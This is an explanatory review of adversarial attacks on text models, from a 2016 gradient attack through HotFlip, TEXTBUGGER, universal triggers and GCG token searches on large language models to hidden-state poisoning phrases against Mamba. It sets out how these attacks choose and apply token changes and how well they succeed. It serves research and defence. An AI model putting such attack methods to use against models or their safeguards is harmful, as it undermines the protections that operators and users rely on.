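Later authors disagree about whether the 2016 paper was the first attack on text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) calls Papernot the first to generate adversarial examples for text, and Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020) write in *FastWordBug* that this is true as far as they know. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) instead credits a 2017 paper by Bin Liang and colleagues. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* credits Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who in 2017 misled question-answering systems by adding distracting sentences to the passages.

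The 2016 attack appeared in April of that year, before both 2017 papers, so neither of them can have been first in the broad sense. The survey that credits Jia and Liang describes the 2016 attack itself some pages later. Bin Liang and his co-authors also used a different method. They used gradients to find the phrases that most influenced a convolutional classifier, but according to the survey they made the edits by hand.

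But attacks on text are older than all of these papers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) traces them to work on linear spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and Meek (2005). A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so a few words with favorable weights can change how it classifies an email.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already attacked a network with recurrent connections, but Papernot and colleagues appear to have been the first to use a neural network's gradients to turn a text into an adversarial example made of dictionary words.

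The paper's early date is also weak evidence of its influence on later attacks. Huq and Pervin credit the paper, but they say it chose replacement words at random and don't mention its sign-matching rule.

### Descendants and siblings

The clearest descendant is an attack on malware classifiers in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017). Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues quote the sign-matching rule and adapt it to insert calls into a program's sequence of system calls instead of replacing words.

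A related approach moves the word embeddings with an image attack such as FGSM and then rounds each one to the nearest real word. If the step is too small, each embedding rounds back to its original word and the attack has no effect. In the earlier example with four coordinates, this happens for any step below 0.05 per coordinate, because word A is 0.1 away in each. PEZ, a later method that Akar (2026) describes in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, avoids the problem by keeping a continuous copy of the embeddings. It computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens but applies it to the continuous copy, so small steps can add up until the nearest token changes.

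*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used the nearest-word approach as a baseline. TEXTBUGGER ranks words by the Jacobian, tries five small edits to each, such as a misspelling or a close synonym, and keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most. On an LSTM that classified full-length IMDB reviews with 90.7% accuracy, the nearest-word version of FGSM succeeded 31.5% of the time, and TEXTBUGGER succeeded 86.7% of the time. Random changes to 10% of the words succeeded only 0.8% of the time. The nearest-word attack changed a similar share of the words, 9.0% on average, so the gradient clearly helped, even though rounding to the nearest word lost much of its information.

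In the same tests, the recurrent classifier, an LSTM, was harder to fool than the two without recurrence. TEXTBUGGER succeeded on 86.7% of reviews against the LSTM, compared with 90.5% against a convolutional network and 95.2% against a linear model.

Bin Liang's work started a separate line of attacks, which Suranjana Samanta and Sameep Mehta automated with an algorithm that goes through the words in order of their gradients and deletes, replaces or adds to them. Soll and colleagues ran a version of this algorithm on a convolutional network that classified Amazon film reviews. It needed 14.76 changes per review on average, but the median was 3 and the most common number was 1. A few reviews that needed many changes accounted for most of the average. The 2016 paper's average of 9.18 could come from a similarly uneven distribution.

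Soll and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a defense that Papernot and others had developed for image classifiers. It trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of on plain labels. On the Amazon reviews, it lowered the attack's success rate from 98.4% to between 96.1% and 97.4%, depending on the setting. Papernot's image attack worked on text with some adaptation, but this defense gave text classifiers almost no protection.

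### HotFlip

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, also estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient, but it keeps the sizes that the sign-matching rule discards. Its derivation starts from one-hot vectors. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, the one-hot vector x for a word has 10,000 entries, all of them 0 except for a single 1 at that word's place in the dictionary. The word's embedding e can then be written as a sum over the whole dictionary:

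e = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + … + x_V e_V

Here e_u is the embedding of word u, and V is the number of words. Write g for the gradient of the loss J with respect to e. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to one entry of the one-hot vector is

∂J/∂x_u = e_u · g

Replacing word a with word b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

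∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a = (e_b − e_a) · g

The attacker picks the replacement with the highest score. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the left-hand side, mainly for characters, and the right-hand side can be derived from it for any model that uses embeddings.

The earlier example gave the gradient of the current class's logit, and the attacker wants to lower that logit. If the loss is the negative of the logit, HotFlip's scores are 0.12 for A, 0.79 for B and −0.43 for C, so it would pick B, while the sign-matching rule picked A.

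B's move is also better aligned with the direction of steepest increase in the loss, with a cosine of about 0.90 against 0.88 for A. HotFlip's formula gives the old word a score of exactly 0, so an attacker can also see that no replacement is expected to help when none scores above 0. HotFlip's weakness is that it favors long moves, for which a first-order estimate is least reliable.

HotFlip also specifies how to choose which position to change, which the 2016 algorithm left open. It compares every replacement at every position and takes the best. This requires one run of the model and one gradient computation, whereas testing every single-character change would take 13,800 runs for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70.

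HotFlip combines several changes with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts at each step. It recomputes the gradient for each text before choosing the next change, and scores a series of changes by adding their estimated gains. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because every later character in the word moves by one place.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a network that sorted news articles into four topics. The network built word representations from characters and passed them to a two-layer LSTM. They let the attack change up to 10% of the characters and kept ten texts in the beam. The attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average when it only had to make the network choose a wrong topic. When the network also had to give the wrong topic at least 90% confidence, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of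 the articles.

HotFlip allowed a character change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, since a typo is less likely to alter the meaning than another real word. In a test with crowd workers, median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the changes had little effect on people's ability to identify the topic.

Fooling a model by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier of film-review sentences. Each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not replace very common words such as "the" or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two replacements per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly.

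These rules would have excluded the 2016 paper's replacement of "I" with "Excellent", which changes the part of speech. The 100% success rate in 2016 therefore measures whether unrestricted word replacements can change the label, while the 2% here measures whether one or two near-synonyms can. The near-synonym attack by Kuleshov and colleagues succeeded far more often, so the 2% isn't a general limit.

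HotFlip was fast enough to use for adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as it trains. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared four kinds of training on the news classifier:

| Training | Errors on unaltered articles | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
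| With HotFlip's character changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The embedding noise followed the gradient too, but it did not correspond to any real text. Training on real characters protected the model better, which suggests that the extra work of finding valid text is worthwhile for defense as well as attack. Even after this training, the attack succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The training used a faster and weaker version of the attack that made all its changes at once, while the test attack used the full beam search.

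HotFlip resembles the 2016 attack but shows little sign of being based on it. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe earlier work on text as focused on black-box heuristics, overlooking the white-box attack from the year before. They cite Papernot only for a test of how well people recognize altered images. Both attacks build on the same earlier work on images.

### From classifiers to language models

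Later attacks used HotFlip's dot product more widely than the 2016 paper's sign-matching rule. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used it to find universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that cause the same kind of error on many different inputs. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so a token scored well only if it was expected to help across the batch. The 2016 attack had to be run separately on each review.

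Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar score to large language models. It searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen output more likely. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that works best. The 2016 algorithm did not test candidates this way. In the four-coordinate example, B might rank first on the shortlist, but GCG would choose A if B's long move turned out worse than estimated.

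GCG remains a standard method. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) uses it to represent attacks that search over tokens. For attacks that alter the embeddings directly, the paper still uses FGSM's sign step, but speeds it up by predicting the gradient from the model's hidden states instead of computing it. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) ranks candidate tokens by direction before size, which partly restores the priority that the sign-matching rule gave to direction.

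Researchers also use these searches to study how models work. Akar modified GCG to examine steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. One vector makes a model answer in German. Akar built it by averaging the differences between the model's activations on German and English versions of the same questions and answers, then searched for a string of tokens that would produce the same activations as adding the vector.

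The string reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly, and it transferred well to other prompts and models. Ordinary input could therefore produce an internal state that researchers had created by editing the model. Akar ran the search again with embeddings that could take any value, to get an upper bound on how well real tokens could do. The gap between the two results is the effect of restricting the search to a finite vocabulary, the same restriction that led Papernot and his colleagues to the sign-matching rule.

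### Recurrence in newer models

Most of today's large language models are transformers, which don't pass a single hidden state from token to token. Their attention mechanism lets each position draw directly on all earlier ones. An attacker can differentiate a transformer without unfolding a loop, so the 2016 paper's adaptation of the Jacobian isn't needed there. Recurrence has returned, however, in state space models such as Mamba, whose computing cost grows more slowly with the length of the text. At each step, Mamba updates its hidden state by

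h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + B(t) · x(t)

A(t) determines how much of the old state remains, and B(t) determines how much of the new token enters the state. Both depend on the current token. The entries of A(t) that matter lie between 0 and 1, so information fades unless they stay close to 1.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, analyzed this fading with the same derivatives that make up the 2016 paper's Jacobian. They proved that in one layer of a state space model, the derivative of the output at step t with respect to the input at step s shrinks at least exponentially with the distance t − s. In the earlier example of a simple network with w = 0.5, the derivative also shrinks exponentially, halving at each step.

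They then tested how this affects robustness by feeding small images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and adding random noise to 32 of them. Noise on the last 32 pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to chance for ten classes, while noise on the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. A transformer's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 53.5% with noise on the last 32 pixels and to 44.7% with noise on the first 32. The Mamba result supports Anderson and colleagues' choice to change the most recent words first, though the evidence comes from random noise in images. The 2016 classifier averaged its LSTM's outputs over the whole review, which should make the position of a word matter less.

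*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studied a different weakness, which is that a short phrase can overwrite what the hidden state holds. If each token of a six-token phrase halves the old state, less than 2% of it remains. Unlike a transformer, a purely recurrent model can't look back at the earlier text.

To measure the damage, they collected 120 abstracts of research papers and wrote two true-or-false questions about each. The model read one abstract, then one of seven disruptive phrases, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means that every answer was correct. The averages below are for prompts without any warning or reminder to the model:

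| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Average score with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba lost more than 60% of its score, and five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but comparing the two reveals little because Pythia already scored so close to chance that it could hardly drop further. SmolLM3 did not start near chance, but unlike Mamba, it was trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable Mamba model with that training, so they base their argument on the mechanism.

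With the best six-token sequence from an automated search, the state of Mamba's first layer was almost the same whether or not an abstract came before the sequence (cosine similarity 0.997), which is direct evidence that the sequence overwrites that state. The damage depended only partly on what the phrases meant. In a larger set of phrases, one with a harmless message lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for a matching phrase about deleting information. But overwriting the first layer was not enough to cause the greatest damage, which was more closely linked to unusually large activations in the middle layers.

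This attack and the 2016 one both target a network with a hidden state, but they have little else in common. The seven phrases in the Mamba test required no gradients, and they made the model lose information rather than produce a particular answer. Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention, kept its near-perfect score in this test, probably because its attention layers could still access the original abstract.
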